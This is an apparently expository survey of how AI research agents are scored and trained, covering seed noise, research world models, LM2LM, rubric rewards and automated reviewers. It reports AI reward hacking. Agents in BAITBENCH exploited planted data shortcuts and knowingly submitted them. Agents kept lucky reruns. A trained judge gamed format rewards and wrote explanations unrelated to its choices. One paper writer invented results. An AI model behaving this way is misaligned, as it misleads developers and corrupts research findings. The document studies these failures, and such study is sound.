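An experiment's result depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the model's starting values. Lin and colleagues ran each unchanged training recipe three times, and the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0008 bits per byte on one task and 0.0056 on another. A proposal that lowers the loss by 0.005 is very likely a real improvement on the first task, but on the second it could easily be chance. Picking the best of several proposals makes this worse, because the luckiest of eight proposals that change nothing will on average look about 1.4 standard deviations better than it is, assuming normally distributed noise. Averaging four runs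 of each experiment halves the noise but takes four times the compute.

Published gains can have the same weakness. In one test, Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-5's attempts with those of an open model and reported that an 8-billion-parameter student improved by 3.0% on average. The student's score rose by 0.171 on one seed, fell by 0.081 on another and barely changed on the third, so the average gain depends on a single seed.

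Random errors like these mostly just slow training, unless an agent can rerun an experiment and keep the luckiest result, as agents did in InnovationEval.

An idea's score can also depend on how well it is implemented. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own proposals for the GRPO problem, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's proposals. Many of the zeros given to failed runs therefore reflected the limits of the model writing the code. Code that runs may still be a poor test of the idea. Sonnet proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers, which Si and colleagues note is close to a recently published method. Its implementation scored 19.2%, while the unchanged code scored 48.0%. The idea may be bad for this problem, or the bonus for variety may have been too large, but the reward is the same in both cases.

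A result may also fail to hold under other conditions. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best solutions work on larger models or other data. Lin and colleagues found evidence that even small changes in conditions can matter. One proposal replaced part of a model's attention mechanism, which controls how it uses earlier words, and improved the result on its training task by 1.43%. On held-out tasks from the same model family, with different model sizes or training budgets, proposals that included the change raised the loss by an average of 0.0164 bits per byte. Another change, to how the learning rate falls during training, helped in all 15 runs on one model family but in only one of eight on another, whose standard recipe already lowered the rate to zero. A developer can reward performance at several sizes, but that takes more compute, and the largest models will usually still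 go untested.

Finally, the metric can fail to measure what the developer cares about. Yu and colleagues examined which of their agents' actions tended to come before an improvement. The most successful included choosing training data that resembled the benchmark and changing the template that formats questions and answers. These are legitimate ways to raise a score, and some may make a model more useful. But a model that learns to put its answer where the scoring program expects it gains points without knowing anything more, so training an agent on such scores would teach it to fit models to tests.

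### Shortcuts in the data

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Si and colleagues ran into it several times while developing their system, when a proposal changed the attention mechanism so that the model could see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the model. They changed the final test so that the model predicts one token at a time, and kept the scoring code for the GRPO problem out of the implementer's reach.

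Protecting the scoring program doesn't help when the shortcut is in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants such shortcuts in three artificial prediction tasks. In one, each row belongs to a source, such as a user, with a fixed offset that the other columns can't predict. The same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can get a very low error by looking up a user's past values. This method fails on a hidden test that contains only new users. Another task has near-copies of the test rows in its training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so any real success above 50% is impossible.

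Seven agents worked to improve their public score, and two language models judged whether each final solution involved reward hacking. In half the runs, the instructions prohibited such shortcuts.

| Agent | All runs | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
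| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Overall | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 46.8%. The rule made a large difference only to GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. The rate ranged from 82.5% on the repeated-users task to 16.3% on the coin-flip task.

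These figures include more than deliberate cheating. Looking up a returning user's past values is sensible if the finished system will serve the same users, and agents that weren't given the rule had not been told otherwise. The judges also counted a solution with clean code as hacking if its public score collapsed on the hidden test. Still, in most of the hacked runs, the agents named the shortcut or questioned the method and submitted the solution anyway. The tasks are artificial, and agents may behave better in real research. In a few early trials on pretraining a small language model, Prasad and colleagues saw no clear cheating even when they pressured the agents. But in trials on post-training, where they had removed the rules against specific cheats, agents cheated in four of five runs on a programming benchmark.

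When a judge is used in training, any shortcut that raises the public score earns more reward, whatever the agent intended. The agents found such shortcuts in more than half of their runs without having trained on these tasks, so training would have many examples to reinforce.

Basing the reward on the hidden test would remove the incentive to exploit the shortcut. In the two tasks with a real signal, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for hacked solutions and 0.012 for the others. But Prasad and colleagues could build a hidden test without the shortcut because they had planted the shortcut themselves. In real research, the developer may not know which shortcuts the data contain.

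### Questions, explanations and importance

Even a perfect measurement would score only part of a research project. Si and colleagues chose the two problems, the starting code and the metric before the ideator wrote anything. Execution reward can compare two ways of pretraining a small model faster, but it doesn't measure whether faster pretraining was the right thing to study. A loss on one problem and an accuracy on another have no common scale, so someone has to decide how much each is worth before a program can compare the projects. Developers can also write a metric for some alignment problems, such as training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, but they still have to choose the problem.

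Execution reward doesn't score explanations either. Claude Opus 4.5's best pretraining solution combined several changes to the architecture with new numerical settings and an average of saved models. The measured loss applies to the whole combination and doesn't show which parts made it work. To find out, a researcher would remove the parts one at a time and rerun the experiment. Most of those runs would probably score worse than the full combination, so a model rewarded for each result would learn not to propose them.

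The coin-flip task in *BAITBENCH* shows a related problem. The correct finding is that the data contain nothing to learn, but an agent that reports this scores about 50%, less than one that fits the public labels. A developer could add a reward for correct negative findings, but only on tasks where somebody already knows the answer is negative.

The score also doesn't measure novelty or importance. Some proposals in Si and colleagues' search closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which suggests the models can produce publishable ideas, but an idea gets the same reward whether it is new or already in print. A minor adjustment that lowers the loss by 0.01 gets as much reward as a new principle that does the same, even if the principle would lead to many further improvements. Si and colleagues suggest adding measures of novelty and interest to the reward but don't say how to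 compute them.

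## Predicting results without running every experiment

A research world model predicts what an experiment would yield without running it. As a judge, it replaces hours of processor time with one call to a language model, so a developer can score tens of thousands of research proposals on a modest budget. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, give it this form:

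$$\hat{g} = M(E, a, H)$$

A model $M$ predicts the gain $\hat{g}$ that a proposed change $a$ would produce over the unchanged starting point in a research environment $E$, given a collection $H$ of past experiments. The environment includes the starting model, its data, the training budget and the test that measures success. The change, such as a new learning-rate schedule, is written as an edit to the code or settings. Each experiment in $H$ includes its environment, its change and its measured gain. Repeat runs of the same experiment differ by chance, so $\hat{g}$ is an estimate of the median gain.

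Wang and colleagues used ordinary language models as $M$, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, without training them for the task. The prompt contains the environment, the change and the past experiments as text, and the model returns a number. A developer can therefore update the judge just by adding a record to its prompt.

### What past experiments add to a prediction

Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 records from nine environments, which took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. Six environments involve pretraining small language models, two involve later training on mathematics and code, and one involves making a finished model run faster. In five of the nine environments, the judge ranked changes it hadn't seen, with and without records from the same environment. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured rankings. The last column is for nearest-neighbour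 prediction, a simple statistical method that finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain.

| Environment | Changes to rank | Claude, no records | Claude, with records | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (OLMo3-100M) | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining (diffusion model) | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics training | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
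| Code training | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Faster inference | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

With records, the mean correlation rose from 0.506 to 0.774. Some of that rise probably comes from recognising changes that resemble earlier ones, since nearest-neighbour prediction also did well on OLMo3-100M. But with the same records, the language model predicted better than the nearest-neighbour method in every environment.

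A more demanding test is to predict results in a new environment that has no records of its own. Wang and colleagues took five pretraining environments in turn, gave the judge 244 records from the other four and asked it to rank 71 changes. The mean correlation rose from 0.628 without records to 0.729 with them, while nearest-neighbour prediction reached only 0.36. The benefit is less certain here. In two of the five environments, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement includes zero, and in one of those the predicted gains were slightly less accurate with records than without. The five environments are also quite alike, since they all pretrain small models that generate text one token at a time and use the same ten tests. Wang and colleagues didn't test, for example, whether records from pretraining help to predict the results of code training.

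A case from Nanochat, a small open-source language model, shows why similar changes can have opposite effects. The proposed change was a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so nearest-neighbour prediction gave a fall of 0.018 bits per byte in the model's error in predicting text. In the real run, the error rose by 0.036. Nanochat's standard recipe already uses Muon, so a change that might introduce a better optimizer elsewhere could only alter the existing one here. Claude predicted a rise of 0.035 without any records, using only its general knowledge of training methods.

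In general, though, records helped much more than extra reasoning. On OLMo3-100M, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892. Across 13 language models, the correlations ranged from -0.362 to 0.621 without records and from 0.638 to 0.896 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. This comparison used 320 records from the environment under test, the most favourable case. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants a better judge should keep the results of failed experiments, which most research papers leave out.

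Better predictions also led to better choices of what to run. When the judge chose three of 16 changes, records from the same environment reduced the gap between the best change available and the best one chosen by 58.2% on average. Records from other environments reduced it by 52.2%. Wang and colleagues then replayed an eight-round project on OLMo3-100M in which the judge could select 24 experiments. The best gain at the end was 15.8% higher with records from the same environment and 11.6% higher with records from other environments. Predicting the results of 16 changes cost about $6.30, around 5% of the price of one typical experiment.

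### Comparing candidates instead of forecasting scores

A judge that only chooses among candidates doesn't need to predict the size of each gain. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found in early trials that language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute scores, so they asked the models which of two candidates looked more promising. They call such a judge a research preference model.

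They added the judge to AIRA-dojo, an agent that repeatedly takes its best program so far, modifies it and runs the result. With the judge, the agent writes 15 modifications at each step. The judge compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The judge sees each candidate's plan and code, along with earlier programs and their scores. One version of the judge only reads this material. The other first spends five minutes on small trial experiments, such as training on part of the data, but skips them when the agent is only fixing a bug.

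The test was AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning tasks from published papers. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on record and 1 matches the best published result. Each run lasted 24 hours on one processor, and the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and judged them.

| How the agent chooses which candidate to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judge reads the candidates | 0.711 |
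| Judge also runs short trials | 0.729 |
| Runs all the candidates and keeps the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row shows roughly what perfect judgement at each step would achieve, because Foster and colleagues didn't count the time spent on losing candidates. Reading alone captured about 42% of the possible improvement, and short trials raised that to about 70%. Both versions matched the ordinary agent's final score after about 15 hours. But the results vary a lot between runs. A randomly chosen run with either judge beats one without it about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals start just above 50%.

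Short trials made a larger difference when Foster and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier projects. GPT-5 picked the better program 64.7% of the time by reading and 78.5% of the time with five minutes of trials. Four hours of trials raised this only to 84.0%, so most of the benefit came early. As in other tests, the agent running the trials tended to stop with much of its time unused, so Foster and colleagues told it that it had 45 minutes.

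The judges' written reasoning is consistent with the finding about records. Judges were right 62.4% of the time when they cited no measured scores from earlier programs, 68.3% when they cited any, and 81.2% when they cited five or more. They chose slightly worse when they argued from a model's architecture. These are only correlations, and some pairs may have had more relevant history to cite.

Developers can also train a judge to make such comparisons. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of published ideas from public leaderboards, mostly by having a language model summarise each paper's method without its results. The judge receives a research goal and two ideas, and predicts which idea scored higher. They counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the right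 idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. After training on the pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

The leaderboards all covered language tasks, and the training and test ideas came from the same years. On newer leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, the trained model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. Part of the drop comes from harder pairs, since that test included close results that the original test mostly excluded. But the drop also suggests that much of the model's advantage over GPT-5 came from knowing one field well. The pairs may be easier than those a working researcher faces, because every idea in them was good enough to appear in a paper with a clear description, while a model learning to write proposals produces many that don't work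 at all.

Mule and colleagues also wanted the judge to explain its choices, but training it to do so led to reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the judge gained 3 points for a right choice, lost 3 for a wrong one, and earned up to 1 point for following a format with a reasoning section and a clearly marked answer. Partway through training, it stopped writing reasoning but still earned the format points. After the researchers added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, it began repeating three or four sentences before its answer. Its choices were still right 72.7% of the time.

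Training the model first to imitate real explanations mostly solved the problem with one reinforcement-learning algorithm. With another, the explanations shrank to remarks such as one idea being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The reward depended only on the choice and the format, so the explanation did not have to be the real reason for the choice. Developers who read a judge's explanations to check its judgement may therefore be misled.

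Mule and colleagues suggest using their models to reward research agents but didn't test this. Foster and colleagues used their judge only to select candidates. A judge that selects well from existing candidates may do worse once a model has learned to write candidates that the judge scores highly.

### Training a model on predicted gains

Lin and colleagues tested this with LM2LM, the method behind the proposal-writing experiment described earlier. It uses three language models. The proposer, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, suggests how to improve a small language model's training recipe and is the only one of the three whose parameters change. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, predicts the gain from each proposal. The builder, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code when a proposal needs a real run.

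Each time, the proposer receives a task and up to eight earlier experiments on it. The task fixes the model's type, size, data and training budget. The proposer then chooses changes from a library of architectures, optimizer settings and training objectives that the researchers compiled. It can combine changes, set numerical values and suggest new variants of some settings. The judge starts with 100 real experiments in its prompt.

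The reward starts from the predicted gain $\hat{g}$:

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\hat{g}}{\tau},\ -6,\ 6\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a typical difference between results on that task. It is the larger of the standard deviation of three unchanged runs and a measure of the spread of the judge's predictions for the task. Dividing by $\tau$ puts all the tasks on a common scale. Clipping then replaces anything above 6 with 6 and anything below -6 with -6, so that a single extreme prediction doesn't dominate the training. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.004, a predicted gain of 0.012 becomes 3, and a predicted gain of 0.05 becomes 12.5, which is clipped to 6.

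Predicted gain alone would reward a proposer for repeating a known success, so the full reward for proposal $i$ depends on whether it is new and usable:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i + b_i & \text{if the proposal is new and usable} \\ R_{\min} - 1 & \text{if it repeats an earlier one} \\ -6 & \text{if the builder can't implement it} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward of any new, usable proposal in the group, so a repeat always ranks below all of them. The term $b_i$ is a bonus for diversity:

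$$b_i = 0.3\,\sigma_G\,\tilde{d}_i$$

To calculate $\tilde{d}_i$, the training program counts how many usable proposals in the group make the same kind of change, takes one divided by that number, and standardises the result across the group. $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of the group's predicted rewards. If seven of eight proposals alter the learning-rate schedule and one alters the attention mechanism, the attention proposal gains roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. That is enough to favour an unusual proposal over a slightly better common one, but not over a much better one. In the rounds that supply proposals for real runs, promising changes that have rarely come up on the task before get a smaller bonus.

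These terms address the collapse onto a few simple changes that Si and colleagues saw. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward, as in GRPO. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so groups with larger differences in reward count for more.

In 96 updates, the judge scored about 25,000 proposals, while Lin and colleagues ran only 200 experiments. Because real experiments were scarce, the training program filled some of the histories shown to the proposer with earlier proposals and their predicted results. An error by the judge could therefore affect both the proposer's reward and the evidence it used to make its next proposal.

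### How the judge's accuracy changed during training

The paper's most important result is that the judge became less accurate as the proposer trained against it. Lin and colleagues trained one proposer against a judge that kept its original 100 records throughout. At several points, they ran the proposer's suggestions on standard language models, four in each of 60 research situations from outside the training set, and compared their ranking by actual results with the judge's ranking. The judge's pairwise accuracy fell from 72% after 16 updates to 37% after 128, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

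Training over-optimised the proposer against a fixed judge. The proposer came to favour whatever the judge rated highly, including changes whose gains the judge overestimated. Once such changes were common, the judge kept ranking them above better alternatives, so it was wrong more than half the time. After 16 updates, 18% of the proposals that training encouraged were worse than their group's average. By update 128 the figure was 55%, so training was mostly pushing the proposer in the wrong direction.

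One change to the NanoChat recipe accounts for part of the decline. It altered how many tokens the model processes before each update, and none of the original 100 records covered it. The judge gave it rewards of 0.7 to 1.25, but its real reward on tasks outside the training set was about -1.46. The share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from about 30% at the start to 79% by update 64.

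In the full method, Lin and colleagues recalibrated the judge three times, after updates 16, 40 and 64. Each time, they ran about 30 of the proposer's highest-rated suggestions, spread across tasks, and added the results to the judge's prompt. The first batch included seven proposals with the NanoChat change, and five made the model worse. The judge then rated the change at -1.66, close to its real value, and the share of NanoChat proposals containing it fell to 8% by update 64. After a fourth recalibration and 128 updates, the judge's pairwise accuracy was 61%.

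The figures of 37% and 61% come from different proposals, because the two proposers had learned different habits. Lin and colleagues therefore also had the judge score the same proposals, all from the recalibrated run, with the old records and with the new ones:

| Updates | Accuracy with the original 100 records | Accuracy with the latest records |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49% | 64% |
| 96 | 46% | 61% |
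| 128 | 44% | 61% |

The difference is 17 points instead of 24 on identical proposals, and it comes from the records alone. The judge was right only 61% of the time, and about a third of the proposals it encouraged were below their group's average. But its errors were no longer large enough to reverse the direction of training.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* also trains an agent on predicted results and corrects them with real runs. According to Lin and colleagues, the method fits a mapping from predicted to real scores at every step. The mapping is monotone, so by itself it can shrink an exaggerated gain but can't correct the order of two wrongly ranked proposals, whereas new records can do both.

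### Why testing the top-rated proposals works better

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of using 200 experiments. All three started with the same 100 records. The table shows the average gain on standard language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| How they chose the other 100 experiments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The proposer's top-rated suggestions, in three rounds | 17.06 |
| Random suggestions from the proposer, in three rounds | 10.84 |
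| Random records from the library, added at the start | 14.76 |

Overestimates near the top of the ranking do the most damage, and testing the top-rated proposals catches those errors before training spreads them. A random test is just as likely to check a proposal that the judge rates poorly, which training would discourage anyway. NanoChat made up five of the 40 training tasks, so a random batch of 30 proposals would be expected to include only one or two with the harmful change. The actual random batch included none, so the judge kept rewarding the change until the second round of tests, after update 40. The proposer took time to respond to the correction, and the change's share of the NanoChat proposals peaked at 80% at update 48.

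The random batch included the misleading result mentioned earlier, a new attention mechanism that helped on its own task and hurt on related ones. With that single success in its prompt, the judge began to reward the change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for held-out tasks in that model family, OLMo-3. The average gain on those tasks fell from 7.39 with top-rated tests to -6.37 with random ones. OLMo-3 supplied 29 of the 60 test situations, so this drop is enough to explain the whole gap between 17.06 and 10.84. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one misleading result, and a different random batch might have done much better. The argument for testing top-rated proposals doesn't depend on this one case, however.

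Testing only top-rated proposals has a drawback that the averages don't show. If the judge underestimates a good idea, the idea is never tested, so the judge never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate, and the proposer learns to stop suggesting the idea. This may be acceptable for ordinary tuning, but the most valuable research ideas often look unpromising. A developer could reserve part of the budget for random or low-rated proposals, and repeat any surprising success before adding it to the judge's prompt.

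### Gains over GPT-6 Sol

For the main comparison, Lin and colleagues ran real experiments on model sizes and training budgets that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives the average gain for each family of standard language models, again in thousandths of a bit per byte. In the table, Qwen3 refers to the architecture of a small model trained from scratch, not the proposer.

| Model family | Situations | Proposer before training | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | LM2LM |
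|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | -10.72 | 5.54 | -1.16 | 7.39 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 3.53 | 20.19 | 29.76 | 67.58 |
| NanoChat | 17 | -11.28 | -1.40 | 0.74 | -1.89 |
| Marin | 2 | -8.12 | 5.85 | 16.56 | 15.15 |
| All | 60 | -7.94 | 6.51 | 6.15 | 17.06 |

Training clearly improved the proposer, which went from making models worse on average to making them better. LM2LM's advantage over GPT-6 Sol is less general than the overall averages suggest, because nearly 80% of LM2LM's total gain came from Qwen3, which made up only a fifth of the situations. Without Qwen3, LM2LM averaged 4.42 and GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.09. LM2LM had the higher average in 57% of the situations against GPT-6 Sol alone and in 52% against GPT-6 Sol with records, so it was about equal to both in a typical situation. On NanoChat, GPT-6 Sol with records did better than LM2LM in all 17 situations, though no method found much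 to improve there.

The results were more consistent on diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol in 83% of 18 situations, and in 72% when GPT-6 Sol had the records. After training, 7.6% of LM2LM's proposals made these models worse, compared with 59.7% before.

A proposer can overtake the model that judged it because picking the better of several proposals is often easier than writing a good one, and because training combines thousands of such judgements with the results of real experiments. Other ways of using the records did worse. Putting 300 records in GPT-6 Sol's prompt produced no overall gain on standard models. Training the proposer to imitate all 300 past proposals lowered its average to -12.19, and imitating only the 114 that had worked lowered it to -22.95. Imitation did help the smaller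 models that Cai and colleagues trained, but those models learned from 17,000 examples.

The experiments, predictions and reinforcement learning in LM2LM cost about $56,000, whereas running every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. The $56,000 excludes the cost of operating the proposer and the builder.

Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer without any Qwen3 tasks or records and tested it on Qwen3. Its average gain was 53.72, compared with 20.19 for GPT-6 Sol alone and 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol given records from the other families. Training with Qwen3 included had given 67.58, so most of what the proposer had learned carried over. However, the test covered only 12 situations in one family, the one where gains were easiest to find. The Qwen3 tasks also used the same training data and tests as the OLMo-3 tasks, so only the architecture and tokenizer were new.

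### From single proposals to research projects

LM2LM rewards each proposal for its immediate gain. Like execution reward, it therefore gives no credit for an experiment that will probably fail but would rule out an explanation or show where to look next. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they studied single proposals, and they leave longer projects and later stages of training to future work. People had already chosen the problem and the measure of success, as in the experiments by Si and colleagues, but here they had also listed the kinds of change the proposer could make.

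The tests outside the training set used models with 115 million to 486 million parameters. To stay accurate on much larger models, the judge would need real results from them, and each run could cost as much as the entire LM2LM experiment. Records from small models might help, as records from other environments did in the study by Wang and colleagues, but the models in that cross-environment test were all small and about the same size.

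The two studies of research world models also aren't independent of each other. Eight people worked on both, and both come from Amazon and several universities. Both appeared in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to replicate them. It would be most useful to replicate the recalibration result, where a few records made a large difference to what the proposer learned.

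## Grading research plans and papers

Measured and predicted gains both need a goal that someone has already turned into a number. A judge that reads text doesn't. A language model can grade a plan for a medical study, or a paper that explains why a method works, in the time it takes to read it. But it is often unclear what the grade measures, because one overall score can mix three different qualities:

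| Quality | What the grader has to see | Bad work that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The claims match the evidence | The paper, code, logs and results | An honest report of a badly designed experiment |
| The method is sound | The plan, or the paper's account of its method | A well-designed study with invented results |
| The paper resembles accepted papers | The text of the paper | A polished imitation of good research |

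### Rubrics taken from published papers

One way to control what a grader measures is to give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. Experts don't have time to write one for every research question, so Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models extract rubrics from published papers. Their training procedure has five steps:

1. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and writes up to three samples. Each contains a research goal, 15 draft criteria for judging a plan, and a reference solution based on the paper.
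2. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best sample from each paper. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 goals for training.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans for it.
4. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B grades the plans with the help of the rubric and the reference solution. It lists each plan's weaknesses, then goes through the criteria one by one. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.
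5. GRPO makes the higher-scoring plans more likely.

The reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{criteria in the rubric}} - p$$

where $p$ is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies six of ten criteria earns 0.6, or -0.4 if it is too long. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early runs, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more of the criteria. The grader starts out no more capable than the model it grades, but it has an easier job, because it can see what a good plan should contain.

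One research goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read before using software tools. According to one criterion, the plan should avoid overfitting by comparing successive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop revising. A grader can use this to catch a plan that has no stopping rule or describes one only vaguely. The grader can't tell whether the rule would stop at the right point or whether the revised documentation would help, because both depend on an experiment. It might also fail a plan that avoids overfitting in another way, such as testing each version on new tasks. The criterion comes from the original paper's solution, so it partly measures how closely a plan resembles that solution.

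Goel and colleagues tested the result with 25 machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. The trained model's plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. The experts rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

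The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. So training made the plans more thorough but more complicated. In 73.4% of comparisons, the experts predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better results, but nobody carried out any of the plans to check.

In tests with a smaller model, training worked best when the grading used both the rubrics and the general guidelines. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the untrained model's plans satisfied 12.0% of the criteria. Training raised this to 29.7% with both, 20.9% with the guidelines alone, and 19.8% with the rubrics alone.

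Some of the improvement carried over between fields. A model trained on medical goals scored 15% higher, in relative terms, than the untrained model on machine learning goals. It had probably learned general planning habits, which is encouraging for training a general research assistant. But language models graded this comparison, so the model may also have learned to write plans that language models grade highly. When a panel of three leading models judged the same pairs of plans as the human experts, the two groups agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.297 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

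Training also showed signs of over-optimisation. After about 120 steps, the frozen grader's scores kept rising, but Claude 4 Sonnet's scores for the same plans began to diverge. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. On cost and effort, the frozen grader's ratings improved during training while Claude's got worse. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results. They could do this because they had a stronger grader to check against, which a developer training the most capable model wouldn't have.

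### Training a paper writer on review scores

Developers tried training on reviews of whole papers before they tried rubrics for plans. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to review papers and another to write them. The reviewer learned from human reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference. The writer first learned to imitate accepted papers. It then wrote three papers for each list of references, and training made the paper the reviewer scored highest more likely and the one it scored lowest less likely. To save time, Weng and colleagues had the writer invent its experimental results, so the score could reflect a paper's idea and presentation but not whether the idea worked.

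On the reviewer's 10-point scale, this training raised the writer's average from 5.12 to 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for human papers accepted by the conferences. The average rose further when the writer produced many papers and kept only the one with the best review score. With 100 papers per selection, it reached 7.02, far above the average for accepted papers. But three human experts gave ten papers selected this way an average of 4.8, below the 5.5 average for ICLR submissions.

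On real papers, the reviewer model had predicted the conference's decision 74% of the time, compared with 75% for an individual expert. But choosing the highest-scoring of 100 papers also favors papers that the model overrates. The comparison between 7.02 and 4.8 is rough, because the experts and the model may have used the scale differently. It still suggests that a judge's accuracy on papers written by people is a poor guide to its accuracy on papers selected by its own scores.

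### Matching the decisions of conferences

The best-known automated reviewer is part of the AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from an idea to a finished paper. According to Sakana AI, one of its developers, the reviewer writes five independent reviews, then combines them into a decision as a senior reviewer would at a conference. It predicted past ICLR decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so a reviewer that rejects everything gets 50%.

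*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its reviewer scored 66% on papers from 2025. These papers came after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff, so memory of the decisions probably doesn't explain the result. The first version of the reviewer, in *The AI Scientist* (2024), scored 65% on papers from 2022.

The human comparison comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same 10% of submissions, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023). Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports 66% agreement between human reviewers, also measured as balanced accuracy. The automated reviewer therefore agrees with human decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other.

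That comparison is rough because, as *GUIDE* (2025) points out, the acceptance rate was 24.5% in the NeurIPS experiment and 31.7% at ICLR 2025. The reviewer's acceptance rate also depends heavily on the underlying model. *GUIDE* found that the 2024 version of the reviewer accepted 17.1% of papers with GPT-4.1-nano, 69.2% with QwQ-32B and 85.4% with DeepSeek-R1.

Agreement between human reviewers is also a low standard for a judge to meet. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examined reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer agreed with the order only 61.0% of the time. A judge can match this level of agreement without being good at recognising good research. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives the example of a conference that accepts papers by their number of references,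 where committees would agree with each other but their decisions would be arbitrary. In *AI meets Peer Review*, Shah objects to testing AI reviewers on past scores because those scores are subjective and biased and may not capture what peer review is for. Some developers train judges on citations instead, but citations measure attention as well as quality.

A balanced accuracy of 69% corresponds to a Youden's index ($J$) of 0.38, and 66% to 0.32. According to the theory by Rad and colleagues, a model could learn from a signal this strong if the errors were random. But an automated reviewer's errors are unlikely to be random. A model in training sends thousands of papers to the same judge, so it can learn that judge's weaknesses more easily than a conference author can, since different people review different papers at a conference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that extra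 reviewers help only as far as they differ, so combining five reviews from one model helps less than it might seem to.

### Approving unsound proposals

A judge that could recognise an unsound method before anyone ran it would save a lot of computing power. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026 and reduced each to its hypothesis and experimental plan, with the results removed. They labelled 458 as unsound and 641 as sound, using human reviewers' soundness scores for the full papers. They left out papers with middling scores and those on which reviewers disagreed widely. Then they asked 12 language models to classify the proposals.

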